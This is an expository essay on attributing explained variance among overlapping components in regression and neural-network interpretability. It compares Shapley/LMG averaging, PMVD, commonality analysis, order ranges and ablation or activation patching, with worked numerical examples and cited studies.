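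A decomposition can be unique without being orthogonal. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) describes one example, the "anchored" decomposition, which measures every effect from a chosen reference input. The earlier function equals 1 when two yes-or-no variables are both yes, and 0 otherwise. If the reference is no-no, changing one variable alone does nothing, so both main effects are zero and the interaction accounts for the entire function. If the reference is yes-yes instead, each variable has a main effect of −1.

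### Purifying interactions

Many additive models estimate main effects and interactions without constraints that separate them. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show how to convert such a model into Hooker's form after training. Their algorithm, for models built from decision trees, starts with the table of interaction values for two variables. It subtracts each row's weighted mean from the row and adds it to the main effect of the corresponding variable. It then does the same for the columns, repeating both steps until every row and column has mean zero. The model's predictions stay the same because every amount subtracted from the interaction is added to a main effect.

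In a model of California house prices, the original interaction between latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, and purification removed this artefact. Fitting main effects first and then fitting interactions to the residuals does not guarantee orthogonal parts. In a model fitted this way to predict deaths in intensive care, purification hardly changed the curve for age but considerably changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory measure, because the interactions had absorbed some of its main effect.

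The weights in the algorithm come from a distribution over the inputs, which the analyst has to choose. The function that equals 1 only when both variables are yes shows what is at stake, even if the variables are independent:

| How often each variable is yes | Average effect of changing one variable to yes | Share of main effects | Share of interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 18% | 82% |
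| 50% | 0.5 | 67% | 33% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 95% | 5% |

The function is the same in every row. When yes is rare, changing one variable usually has no effect because the other is still no, so most of the variance comes from the interaction. When yes is common, the function behaves almost like a sum of two separate effects.

Lengerich and colleagues found this dependence in models that imitate COMPAS, a system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. When they purified the models with uniform weights, with the observed frequencies, and with a mixture of the two, the size of the main effects varied considerably. They also report that effects occasionally changed sign, although they later write that only the strength varied. They recommend weighting by the true distribution of the data, which analysts seldom know. Auditors of a neural network must also decide whether the weights should describe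 the audit dataset or the people on whom a hospital will use the network.

Some tools make this choice without drawing attention to it. *ORACLE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) approximates a trained network with main effects and pairwise interactions on a grid, then centres the tables so that every row and column sums to zero. These sums weight all levels equally, as a Type III comparison weights cells, so with unbalanced data the results can differ from those of a functional ANOVA weighted by the observed inputs. Kim and colleagues find that the method works best when the inputs have a natural grid structure, as in engineering experiments, and is less suited to the internal features of image and text models.

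### Dividing the adjustment equally

All the projections so far leave one part unchanged and change the other. Symmetric orthogonalisation, which the quantum chemist Per-Olov Löwdin introduced in 1950, changes every component. It standardises the components, then replaces them with the orthogonal set closest to them in total squared distance. If Z is the matrix of standardised components and R is their correlation matrix, the new components are ZR^(−1/2).

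This removes the dependence on order. Two components with equal correlations to the target always get equal credit. In the disease and scanner example, where strongest-first ranking gave 74% and 3% of the variance, the symmetric method gives 40.5% and 36.5%. A small change in the correlations changes these figures only slightly.

The drawback is that the credit no longer goes to the original concepts. The component that replaces the disease label is 1.94 × disease − 1.22 × scanner setting, with both labels standardised. A doctor who reads that "disease" explains 40.5% of the logit would probably not realise that the figure refers to this mixture.

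The same thing happens to x + x³:

| Method | Linear component | Cubic component | Credit of linear component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the linear term | 4x | x³ − 3x | 72.7% |
| Protect the cubic term | x − 0.2x³ | 1.2x³ | 1.8% |
| Symmetric | 3.66x − 0.45x³ | 1.45x³ − 2.66x | 29.9% |

The symmetric "linear" component is a curve that rises until x = 1.65 and then falls, whereas protecting one term at least keeps that term easy to interpret.

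The symmetric method also needs components fixed in advance. In an unconstrained semi-structured model, the credits would depend on how training happened to divide the linear effects, and the one-sided projection solves this problem.

### Correcting a concept

Another objection concerns what people do with a model after they have read its explanation. Users of a concept bottleneck can correct a concept that the model got wrong, and the model then recalculates its prediction. If the model has a second, unlabelled channel, that channel often stays as it was. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, want the residual to respond as well. Their model treats the concepts c and the residual variables r for each input as jointly normal, so when a user corrects all the concepts, the expected residual becomes

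μᵣ + Σᵣ꜀Σ꜀꜀⁻¹(corrected c − μ꜀)

Here μᵣ and μ꜀ are the original means, Σ꜀꜀ is the covariance matrix of the concepts, and Σᵣ꜀ is the covariance between the residual and the concepts. If Σᵣ꜀ is zero, no correction can change the residual. Marcou and colleagues therefore want a residual that depends on the concepts without being a mere copy of them.

A truly independent residual contains nothing about the concept, so a defender of orthogonality could reply that there is nothing to update. But a projection guarantees only zero covariance, which is weaker than independence. In the split y = 4x + (x³ − 3x), the two parts are uncorrelated although x completely determines both. If the model estimates x as 1 and a user corrects it to 2, the linear part rises from 4 to 8. If the remainder stays at −2, the new prediction is 6, but the right answer is 10. The formula would also leave the remainder at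 −2, because the remainder's covariance with x is zero.

In a test on bird photographs, Marcou and colleagues kept only 22 of 112 concepts. Their model identified 68.2% of the species correctly, while a comparable model without a residual identified 49.0%. When they corrected all 22 concepts, its accuracy rose above 90%, compared with 84.9% for a linear classifier given only the true concepts.

It is unclear how much of this responsiveness comes from the covariance, because the training also included a loss that rewards correct predictions after the concepts have been corrected. When the researchers removed this loss and enlarged the residual from 20 to 500 variables, correcting the concepts hardly changed the accuracy, even though the model still had its covariance matrix.

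The objection also allows a compromise. The covariance in this model describes uncertainty about a single input, whereas semi-structured regression removes covariance across inputs. Marcou and colleagues note that concepts and residuals can vary together across inputs while having little covariance within any one of them. The reverse is also possible, so a designer could make the average outputs of the two parts orthogonal across the dataset and still let the residual for each input respond to a correction.

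## The case for averaging over all orders

Even with orthogonal parts, an analyst has to decide which part loses the overlap, and sometimes nothing justifies that decision. For example, two scanner settings may have no causal order and be equally simple to describe. If no order is better than another, the analyst can average each component's credit equally over all orders. In the earlier example with two equal components, each component's credit is 0.490 when fitted first and 0.054 when fitted last, so its average is 0.272, half of the total.

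### The formula

Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed this average in a 1980 textbook, and statisticians call it LMG. What a component adds depends on which components came before it but not on their sequence, so one can average over sets instead of orders:

credit of i = Σ [s!(p − s − 1)!/p!] × [R²(S plus i) − R²(S)]

Here p is the number of components, the sum runs over every set S of components other than i, and s is the size of S. The weight is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S precede i. With three components, the increment when i enters first has weight 1/3, the two increments when it enters second have weight 1/6 each, and the increment when it enters last has weight 1/3.

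The increments add up to the full R² in every order, so their averages do too. This is true only with joint refitting. When the stages were frozen in the earlier example, the total was 0.492 in one order and 0.408 in the other, so the averaged credits would add up to 0.450, which is not the R² of either fit.

*Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (Grömping, 2007) describes how researchers in several fields reinvented the method under other names, such as hierarchical partitioning. In 1992 John Stufken pointed out that the method was an application of the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley had introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In regression, the components are the players, and a group's payoff is the R² it achieves on its own.

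Other measures of fit can replace R², but not all of them produce meaningful shares. Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026), in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*, require a measure that is zero for the empty model, never falls when a variable enters, and has a maximum of 1. The log-likelihood is not zero for the empty model, so its shares do not add up to the full model's value. For yes-or-no outcomes and counts, they recommend a version of R² based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which equals the ordinary R² in linear regression. Even ordinary R² can fall when a variable enters if computed on test data, which can make a component's share negative.

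### Three axioms

The case for LMG does not rest only on the lack of a better order. Huettner and Sunder (2012), in *Axiomatic arguments for decomposing goodness of fit*, start from three conditions:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the R² of the full model.
- Monotonicity: if a component's increments stay the same or rise for every set of earlier components, its credit must not fall.
- Equal treatment: two components that are interchangeable in every set receive equal credit.

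The game theorist H. Peyton Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all three, and Miklós Pintér later proved the same for games that come from regressions.

Every alternative so far violates at least one condition. A fixed order gives two interchangeable components unequal credits of 0.490 and 0.054. Unique credits treat them equally but add up to only 0.109 of the 0.544 they explain together. Strongest-first ranking, which ICON uses within each latent concept, violates monotonicity. Suppose x₁ explains 0.50 alone, x₂ explains 0.49 alone and both together explain 0.60. Then x₁ enters first and receives 0.50. If x₂ improves to 0.51 and the total to 0.63, x₁ enters second and its credit falls to 0.12, even though it still explains 0.50 alone and its increment after x₂ has risen from 0.11 to 0.12.

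LMG has no such jump. In the earlier example, it attributes 39.4% of the variance to the disease and 37.6% to the scanner setting, instead of 74% and 3%. A small error in the correlations changes the LMG figures only slightly.

### The cost of averaging

An exact calculation requires the R² of every subset, which means 2ᵖ regressions: 1,024 for ten components and more than a million for twenty. Analysts with more components usually draw orders at random and average the results. Bell and colleagues made this much faster for least squares. They first compress the data to as many rows as there are features. Then, for each sampled order, they use one QR decomposition to solve all the nested regressions, from the first feature alone to the full set, with about as much computation as solving one.

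With 100 features and 100,000 training examples, one order took 67 milliseconds instead of 33 seconds. With 1,000 features and a million examples, the program sampled 29,696 orders in under four minutes on four graphics processors and brought the estimated error below 0.001. Pairing each order with its reverse often more than halved the number of orders needed, but it helped little when the features were strongly correlated. The factorization does not depend on the target, so an auditor could reuse it for every neuron in a layer.

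These shortcuts do not apply if a component is a neural network, because each subset that contains it requires new training. But many staged decompositions have only two parts, and for those the average needs only one more fit, in the reverse order.

### Variants

Grömping's analysis shows what the average does to two standardised components with coefficients β₁ and β₂ and correlation ρ:

credit of x₁ = β₁² + β₁β₂ρ + ½(β₂² − β₁²)ρ²

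The middle term is half of the variance that the two components produce jointly. The last term moves credit from the component with the larger coefficient to the other. If the coefficients are 0.7 and 0.1, the weaker component gets 2% of the explained variance when ρ is 0 but 43% when ρ is 0.9. Grömping defends this levelling as a precaution, because the analyst is less sure which component matters when the two are strongly correlated.

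Barry Feldman's proportional marginal variance decomposition (PMVD), from 2005, reduces the levelling by giving the orders unequal weights. The weight of an order is proportional to

Π 1/(full R² − R² so far)

with one factor for each stage before the last. Orders that explain most of the variance early therefore count most. With two components, the credits are proportional to β₁² and β₂², so the disease and the scanner setting receive 47% and 30%. A component whose coefficient is zero receives nothing, a property called exclusion. The price is that PMVD violates monotonicity, as Huettner and Sunder note. Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, carry the proportional approach over from regressions to models in general.

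Relative weights, which Jeff Johnson introduced in 2000, avoid the search over subsets. The method replaces the components with the closest orthogonal set, as in symmetric orthogonalisation, and calculates the credit for each one. It then passes this credit back to the original components in proportion to their squared correlations with the orthogonal ones, so readers don't have to interpret mixtures of concepts. For two components, the result is identical to LMG. A guide from Iowa State University calls the two methods virtually identical in general, but they can differ noticeably with three components.

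In David Budescu's *Dominance Analysis* (1993), one variable dominates another only if it is more useful in every subset regression that allows a comparison, not just on average. If neither variable meets this standard, neither dominates. Budescu's method also produces a numerical average, which Grömping shows is exactly LMG.

Some statisticians reject averaging. Schreck and Wiesenfarth (2022), in *Decomposition of Explained Variation in the Linear Mixed Model*, object that it is unclear what population quantity the averaging methods LMG and PMVD estimate. They prefer a measure by Hoffman and Pratt, which multiplies each standardised coefficient by the component's correlation with the target. This requires only one fit, and the shares add up to R², but a share can be negative. If two components have correlations of 0.7 and 0.1 with the target and 0.5 with each other, the second component's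 share is −3%, although adding it to the first raises R² by 8 percentage points. Grömping rejects the measure because she considers non-negative shares indispensable. Schreck and Wiesenfarth reply that a negative share is not necessarily wrong, since a variable can reduce the variance of the outcome through a negative correlation with another.

### Irrelevant components that receive credit

If the target depends only on x₁ but x₂ is correlated with x₁, x₂ still gets some credit in every order that puts it first. Il Idrissi (2021) calls this "Shapley's joke". In his example, the output is the sum of two independent inputs, and a third input has no effect on the output but has correlation ρ with the first. The third input still receives a share of ρ²/4, or 20% if ρ is 0.9.

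The earlier hospital example is harder because the hospital label has no effect of its own but correlates with both real causes, age and scanner type.

| Method | Hospital | Age and scanner type together |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest first | 70.6% | 1.4% |
| LMG | 35.0% | 37.0% |
| Relative weights | 26.5% | 45.5% |
| PMVD | 0% | 72.0% |
| Coefficient times correlation | 0% | 72.0% |

LMG halves the false credit, but the hospital still ranks first, with almost twice the share of either real cause. Dominance analysis would not rank the hospital above the real causes. When each is the only predictor, the hospital explains more than age (0.71 against 0.36), but age adds slightly more than the hospital once scanner type is in the model (0.36 against 0.35).

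Grömping replies that a zero coefficient does not prove a component irrelevant. If the hospital determines which patients and scanners appear in the data, it influences the logit through them, and a share of zero would hide that influence. If the label only reflects those two causes, zero is right. The regression is the same in both cases, so Grömping recommends LMG when the user has a causal question and no agreed causal model, and accepts exclusion when the purpose is prediction. An auditor who wants to know what a network computes from an image, rather than how the images came about, has good reason to want exclusion.

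PMVD reliably gives the hospital label a 0% share only if the analyst can estimate the label's coefficient well. Age and scanner type explain 98% of the variance in the label, so with 500 labelled inputs the standard error of its coefficient is about 0.17. An estimate one standard error above zero would raise the hospital's PMVD share from 0% to about 50%, and one standard error below would raise it to about 23%. The LMG share would stay at about 35% in both cases. With 5,000 inputs, the corresponding PMVD shares would be 8% and 5%. Grömping's simulations with four variables show a milder version of this pattern. PMVD varied distinctly more than LMG when the variables were positively correlated, but it was very stable for variables with zero coefficients. Grömping suggests computing both measures and comparing them.

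### Copies

Equal treatment applies to the components on the analyst's list, so the length of the list matters. Return to the two interchangeable components, which receive 50% of the credit each, and add an exact copy of x₁. The copy contains no new information and leaves R² at 0.544. But x₂ now enters first in only a third of the orders, and in the others it follows x₁ or the copy and earns 0.054. Its credit falls to

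0.490/3 + 0.054 × 2/3 = 0.200

or 37% of the total, and the joint share of x₁ and its copy rises to 63%. With nine versions of x₁ the joint share would be 82%, and it approaches 90%, the share that x₁ gets when fitted first. An analyst can therefore favour a concept by labelling it several times, without ever choosing an order. A list of 33,732 concepts like the one for Steerling-8B probably contains many near-synonyms, which would have a similar effect.

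For components that belong together, Huettner and Sunder recommend the Owen value, which averages only over orders in which the members of a group enter one after another. The two versions of x₁ then share 50%, and x₂ keeps the other 50%. In their regression of wages for 850 German men, 14 indicator variables for region form one group with 16.2% of the explained variance. A network auditor could group the indicators for a patient's hospital in the same way.

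Grouping works well for exact copies and for the categories of one variable. For concepts that only overlap, such as age and employment status, the analyst must decide where a group ends, and that choice affects the credit. PMVD does not solve the problem of exact copies, because a fit can divide the coefficient between them in any proportion, so neither can be singled out as the one with a zero coefficient. Coefficient times correlation keeps the copies' joint share at 50%, because their coefficients always add up to the original one.

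A flexible network can reproduce whatever a simpler part explains. In the credit-scoring model for Taiwan, the linear part explains 52.7% of the variance when fitted first and nothing when fitted after such a network, so its average over the two orders is 26.4%. If the analyst divided the explanation into a linear part and two such networks, the linear part would come first in only a third of the orders, and its average would fall to 17.6%. These averages are therefore a poor measure of how linear the model is.

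### What one average hides

Two uncorrelated components that each explain 0.272 of the variance get the same LMG credits as the two overlapping ones. Removing one of the uncorrelated components would lower R² by 0.272, which equals its average credit, but removing one of the overlapping components would lower R² by only 0.054.

Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, measure what the average leaves out. They treat the subsets of components as the corners of a cube with one dimension per component. Each edge adds one component to a subset, and its value is the resulting increment. For component i, they keep the increments on the edges that add i, set all the others to zero, and find the corner values whose differences along the edges come closest to this pattern. The Shapley residual of i is the part of the pattern that these differences don't reproduce. It is zero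 exactly when i adds the same amount to every subset.

In one of their examples, the functions x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃ both equal 3 when every input is 1, and for independent inputs with mean zero, each variable has a Shapley value of 1 in both functions. The residuals are all zero for the first function, but those of x₂ and x₃ are nonzero for the second. The researchers also trained a decision tree to predict whether an office was occupied from the light level and the hour. For one light level at ten in the morning, knowing the light raised the predicted probability by 0.16 if the hour was unknown and lowered it by 0.24 if the hour was known. Averaging these two effects gave light a value near zero, although it affected the prediction strongly.

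For R² with two components, the length of the residual is half the absolute difference between a component's credit when fitted first and its credit when fitted last. It is 0.218 for the overlapping pair and 0 for the uncorrelated pair. The two credits can distinguish components that duplicate each other from components that explain more together than separately, but the length cannot, because it has no sign. Computing the residuals also requires the R² of every subset of components, which limits the method to about 20 to 30 components.

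### Applications to networks

Recent interpretability work often uses Shapley values, but it seldom uses them to divide the variance of a layer. Rane and colleagues do so in their simulations, where order-averaged R² is one of the baselines for ICON. Other studies divide a different quantity:

- *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides an attention head's importance among its three input channels (query, key and value). Three channels have only eight subsets, so the exact formula is cheap.
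- *Who Does What in Deep Learning* (2025) samples orders to estimate how much individual units of a network contribute to its output.
- *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark of explanations for language models, includes ConceptShap, which divides predictive performance among concepts that the user has defined.
- *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025) measures how similar a model's response stays to a chosen target when only some of the concepts in the prompt remain.

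Many studies use SHAP, which applies Shapley values to single predictions. *PiCo* (2026) extracts physical concepts from the embeddings of satellite-data models, fits a classifier to them, and averages the absolute SHAP values over test samples. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) applies SHAP to a classifier that uses attention heads to predict whether a language model's answer is right. In both cases, the SHAP values describe the added classifier, which may rely on different information than the original network does.

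Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested how much this matters for sparse autoencoders. They trained classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from a dictionary of 32,768 features for one layer of GPT-2 Small. For their linear classifier, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. This is the same in every order, so averaging over orders changes nothing. They also trained a small neural network, for which order can matter, on 116 of the features.

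They then increased each of the 116 features in the language model itself and measured how far its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" shifted. The SHAP ranking correlated with the size of these shifts at 0.26 for the linear classifier and 0.28 for the neural one. For the direction of the shifts, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.16, neither statistically significant. On the neural classifier, SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed with one another much better, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80.

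## The case for reporting shared credit without dividing it

An analyst cannot tell overlapping components from unrelated ones by their order-averaged credit, but can do so if the shared credit is left undivided. On this view, the variance that either of two overlapping components could explain is itself a finding, and assigning it all to one of them, or half to each, is a convention that adds no evidence.

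### Commonality analysis

The standard way to report shared credit is commonality analysis, which Nathans, Oswald and Nimon (2012), in *Interpreting Multiple Linear Regression*, trace to the 1960s. It splits R² into a unique part for each component and a shared part for every group of two or more. Three components have three unique parts, three parts shared by pairs, and one part shared by all three. In general, p components have 2ᵖ − 1 parts, which add up to R². With two components, the parts are

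unique to x₁ = R²(x₁, x₂) − R²(x₂)

unique to x₂ = R²(x₁, x₂) − R²(x₁)

shared = R²(x₁) + R²(x₂) − R²(x₁, x₂)

In the earlier example with two equal components, each has a unique part of 0.054. The shared part is 0.490 + 0.490 − 0.544 = 0.436, or 80% of what they explain together.

A component's unique part is its credit when fitted last, and its credit when fitted first is the sum of all the parts that involve it. The other rules divide these same parts in different ways. A fixed order gives each shared part to whichever of its members is fitted first, and order-averaged credit splits it equally among them. Readers can apply any of these rules to the full list of parts, but they can't recover the list from the divided credits alone.

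In the earlier example of a hospital label that only correlates with two real causes, commonality analysis gives the hospital a unique part of zero. The hospital shares 34.6% with patient age and another 34.6% with scanner type, and no other part is larger than 1.4%. A reader can see that the other two labels could also explain all the variance credited to the hospital.

### Image prompts and brain scans

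Some studies of neural networks already report shared credit without dividing it. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained image generators on prompts such as "red square above blue circle". In some of these models, a pretrained text encoder called T5 turns each word into a vector of 4,096 numbers that also reflects the rest of the prompt. For the second shape word ("circle" here), the researchers measured how much of the variation in its vector each part of the prompt explains.

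| Factor | Credit when fitted alone | Credit when fitted last |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape of the second object | 57.8% | 43.9% |
| Spatial relation | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Shape of the first object | 18.9% | 5.0% |

The total R² is 74.9%, and the unique parts add up to 61.0%, so 13.9% is shared. The spatial relation gets the same credit in both positions, so the overlap is between the two objects. This overlap arises because the objects in a prompt always have different shapes, so knowing the second shape rules out one possibility for the first.

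Although this overlap comes from the prompts, its size also depends on the network. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis on the vectors after a small network inside the image generator had transformed them. The shared part fell to about 2% for the same prompts. The first shape's credit when fitted alone fell from 18.9% to 9.0%, while its credit when fitted last rose from 5.0% to 7.2%. Averaging over fitting orders would have shown only a drop from 12.0% to 8.1%, hiding the increase in the shape's unique contribution.

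Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, divided the credit between two whole sets of variables, which they used to predict the brain activity of three people looking at pictures of 720 objects. One set came from the language model LLaMA3-70B, which had processed definitions of everyday objects. The other contained 66 numbers per object, derived from about four million human judgments of which of three objects was the odd one out.

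The researchers separated unique from shared variance in two ways. In the main analysis, they fitted each set alone and then both together, and calculated the language model's unique part as the joint R² minus the R² of the human-derived set. (The printed formula subtracts the language model's own R², which would give the unique part of the other set.) In the alternative analysis, they used orthogonalisation, removing from both the brain activity and the language model's vectors whatever the human-derived set could predict, and then predicted one residual from the other. Ordinary least squares on a single dataset would give the same unique variance either way. The researchers used ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients, and tested it on held-out objects, so the results could have differed, but they were similar.

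The two sets shared a substantial part of the explained variance, especially in higher visual areas. The language model's unique part was modest and mostly in those areas, while the human-derived set explained more on its own in early visual regions. Xu and colleagues wanted to know whether a model trained only on text acquires structure also found in human judgments and brains. The shared part bears directly on that question, and dividing it between the two sets would have hidden the answer.

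### Suppression and negative parts

A shared part can be negative, unlike the overlapping area that the word "shared" suggests. Suppose x₁ correlates with the target at 0.5, x₂ does not correlate with the target at all, and x₁ and x₂ correlate with each other at 0.5. Alone they explain 0.25 and 0 of its variance, but together they explain 0.333, so the shared part is 0.25 + 0 − 0.333 = −0.083.

Statisticians call this suppression. For example, x₁ could be how dark a skin lesion looks in a photograph and x₂ how underexposed the photograph is. Exposure is uncorrelated with the network's output, but it affects how dark the lesion looks. A fit that includes both can correct darkness for exposure, which raises its correlation with the output from 0.5 to 0.58.

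For two components, the shared part is

ρ[2r₁r₂ − ρ(r₁² + r₂²)]/(1 − ρ²)

When all three correlations are positive, the two terms in the brackets offset each other, so the shared part can be small even when the components overlap strongly. If r₁ = 0.6, r₂ = 0.3 and ρ = 0.8, the terms cancel exactly. The shared part is then zero, and the components get 0.36 and 0.09 in either order, even though their correlation is 0.8.

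With more components, the parts can become very hard to interpret, even though they add up correctly. In *Submodularity in Statistics*, Johnson, Stine and Foster (2015) construct variables that together explain everything but explain almost nothing if any one is missing. With three such variables, each unique part is about 100%, each pair's part is about −100%, and the part shared by all three is about 100%.

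Real examples are usually milder. *Emotion and expertise* relates formally trained listeners' ratings of how positive a piece of music sounds to three cues: attack rate (how often notes begin), mode (major or minor key), and pitch height. Together, the cues explain 83.3% of the variance in the ratings.

| Part | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Attack rate only | 12.3% |
| Mode only | 32.4% |
| Pitch height only | 2.5% |
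| Attack rate and mode | 33.5% |
| Attack rate and pitch height | −1.8% |
| Mode and pitch height | 6.8% |
| All three | −2.5% |

Attack rate and mode share the largest part, which a list of three credits could not show. The negative parts here are too small to obscure this.

*Representational structure of perceived food attributes in human occipitotemporal cortex*, a brain-imaging study, is more cautious and focuses on the unique parts, because the signs are hard to interpret when predictors are strongly correlated. But this approach would leave out 80% of what the two equal components explain. Suppression can also affect unique parts. In the photograph example, exposure has a unique part of 0.083 although it is unrelated to the output.

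### The range over all orders

A shorter report gives only the smallest and largest credit each component receives across all fitting orders. For the two equal components, both ranges run from 0.054 to 0.490. In the earlier example with a disease and a scanner setting, the disease label's range is 4.8% to 74.0% and the scanner label's is 3.0% to 72.3%. These two ranges are almost identical, so they don't justify ranking one label far above the other.

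Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020), in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, propose the upper end of this range as a measure of importance. They prove that it is the smallest measure that meets two conditions: a component's importance must be at least the credit it gets when fitted last, and removing other components from the list must never raise it. A component's maximum, unlike its order-averaged credit, stays the same when an exact copy of the component is added to the list. However, the maxima are not shares of a total. For the two equal components, they add up to 0.98, while R² is 0.544.

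Catav and colleagues designed the measure for scientists studying something like a disease, for whom two genes that carry the same information are equally important. They acknowledge that an engineer examining a particular model wants to know which of the genes the model uses. A network auditor usually wants to know the same kind of thing, but the maximum shows only how much a concept could account for. *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) also objects that a rule of this kind can credit features that deserve none, as it would with exposure.

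A variable's largest and smallest credit need not occur when it is fitted first or last. In the music study, pitch height explains 5.1% when fitted first and 2.5% when fitted last, but it adds 9.4% when only attack rate precedes it and 0.8% when only mode does. Both extremes therefore occur in the middle position. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) finds the same pattern in census data used to predict income. The credit for capital gains is smallest when marital status is already in the model and capital losses are not, and largest when capital losses are in the model and marital status is not. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines three measures side by side: credit when fitted alone, credit when fitted last and order-averaged credit. For pitch height these would be 5.1%, 2.5% and 4.2%, so reporting all three would omit both extremes.

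Analysts can find each component's range from its first and last positions alone if R² has diminishing returns, meaning that a component never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it. This takes about two fits per component. Johnson and colleagues explain that R² has diminishing returns exactly when no component acts as a suppressor for another, whatever else is in the model.

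Otherwise, an exact range requires as many fits as an exact average over orders. With many components, an analyst can sample orders as Bell and colleagues do and record each component's smallest and largest lift as well as the mean. Apart from estimation error, a sampled range can be too narrow but never too wide. The risk of missing an extreme is considerable, because with 20 components, exactly a particular set of ten precedes a given component in only about one order in 1.8 million. A directed search can do better. Catav and colleagues derive upper bounds on the maximum lift that let a program skip sets that cannot produce it.

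For the lower end, *MinShap* (2026) gives a shortcut for checking whether the minimum is zero. It assumes that a component that adds nothing to one set adds nothing to any larger set, so the minimum is zero exactly when the credit in last position is zero. Suppression can violate this assumption. For example, exposure gets no credit when fitted first but 0.083 when fitted last.

### Deciding without a ranking

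Commonality analysis soon becomes unmanageable as the number of components grows. It produces 1,023 parts for ten components and would produce 262,143 for the 18 labels in the skin-cancer audit. Nathans and colleagues concede that parts shared by many variables are hard to interpret, although they think trying can be worthwhile.

Even a short list may not help someone who has to make a decision. In the disease and scanner example, 69.2% of the variance is shared, and neither label's unique part reaches 5%. A hospital deciding whether to use this network needs to know whether the network relies mainly on disease or on scanner. A defender of undivided credit would answer that these data give almost no basis for a ranking, so any method that produces one creates false confidence. The hospital would do better to collect images in which disease and scanner vary more independently.

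Ranges can support some decisions without a ranking. An auditor who sets a limit of 5% of the variance can set aside any concept whose maximum is below the limit and should investigate any whose minimum is above it. The rest remain unresolved, including the disease and the scanner. The method depends on a good list of concepts, because a harmless label may have a high minimum if the real cause it stands for is not on the list. If the list has many near-synonyms, almost every minimum will be close to zero, so few concepts will be flagged.

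The usual reply is to group overlapping components and report credit for each group. Nathans and colleagues allow for sets of predictors as well as single ones. Grouping the skin-cancer labels into artifacts and diagnoses leaves only three parts. Wang and colleagues combined the colour and shape of the second object into one factor, which has a unique part of 43.9%. As separate factors, shape has a unique part of 37.5% and colour has one of 4.7%. The remaining 1.7 percentage points come from particular combinations of colour and shape, which separate labels cannot represent.

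Grouping works well when the members of a group call for the same response. An auditor who finds that a network relies on artifacts may not need to know which of two similar rulers it uses. But putting the disease and the scanner setting in one group would give that group 77% in every fitting order and remove the distinction the hospital needs.

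## The case for measuring effects by intervening on the network

A critic can object to dividing variance at all, because a variance share measures how well a variable fits the output, and a variable can fit well even if the network never uses it. On this view, a component deserves credit only if removing it or replacing its value changes the output.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example in which two coordinates of an activation, h₁ and h₂, always have the same value, but the output depends only on h₂. A regression cannot tell them apart, so whichever is fitted first gets all the credit. An experimenter can change h₁ alone and find that the output stays the same, then change h₂ alone and find that it has the whole effect. This works despite the perfect correlation in the data, and it doesn't require choosing a fitting order.

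### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation removes a component. The experimenter runs the network on an input, overwrites the component's output with zero or with its average over a dataset, and lets the later layers compute as usual. The effect is a simple difference:

effect of removing a component = output of the intact network − output with the component overwritten

The weights stay the same, whereas retraining on sex-balanced brain scans produced a different network.

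Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter saves the activations from the Louvre prompt, runs the Colosseum prompt with one component set to its saved value, and measures how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Components that only detect that the text is English, or that it is about a location, do the same thing in both runs and show no effect, so a patching result describes only the contrast between the two inputs.

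Patching can go in two directions. Noising inserts values from an altered prompt into a run on the original prompt, and shows which components the behaviour needs. Denoising inserts original values into a run on the altered prompt, and shows which components are enough to restore the behaviour. Within each direction, every test starts from the same reference run, so the result for one component doesn't depend on which components the experimenter tested earlier.

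Intervening works directly for physical parts of a network, such as neurons, convolutional filters and attention heads (the units that move information between tokens). A concept such as age is not a part, so the analyst must first choose a direction in the activations to represent it, usually by fitting one. If the directions for two concepts overlap, erasing either one first also removes the part they share.

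### When either component suffices and when both are needed

Order also matters for physical parts if their effects aren't additive. Suppose the output is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and depends on components A and B. If either one suffices, removing A changes nothing, but then removing B takes the output from 1 to 0. If both are needed, the first removal takes the output to 0 and the second changes nothing. When components are added to an empty network instead, the first addition raises the output to 1 if either suffices, and the second does if both are needed.

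| Relation between A and B | Removed first | Removed second | Added first | Added second | Average over both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Both needed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Each supplies half | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Removing one component from the full network measures its credit when fitted last, and adding it to an empty network measures its credit when fitted first. Testing components one at a time treats them all equally, but it still puts each in one of these two positions. When either of two components is enough on its own, the two single removals add up to 0 and the two single additions add up to 2, although the total effect to explain is only 1. The Shapley average adds up correctly but is the same in all three rows.

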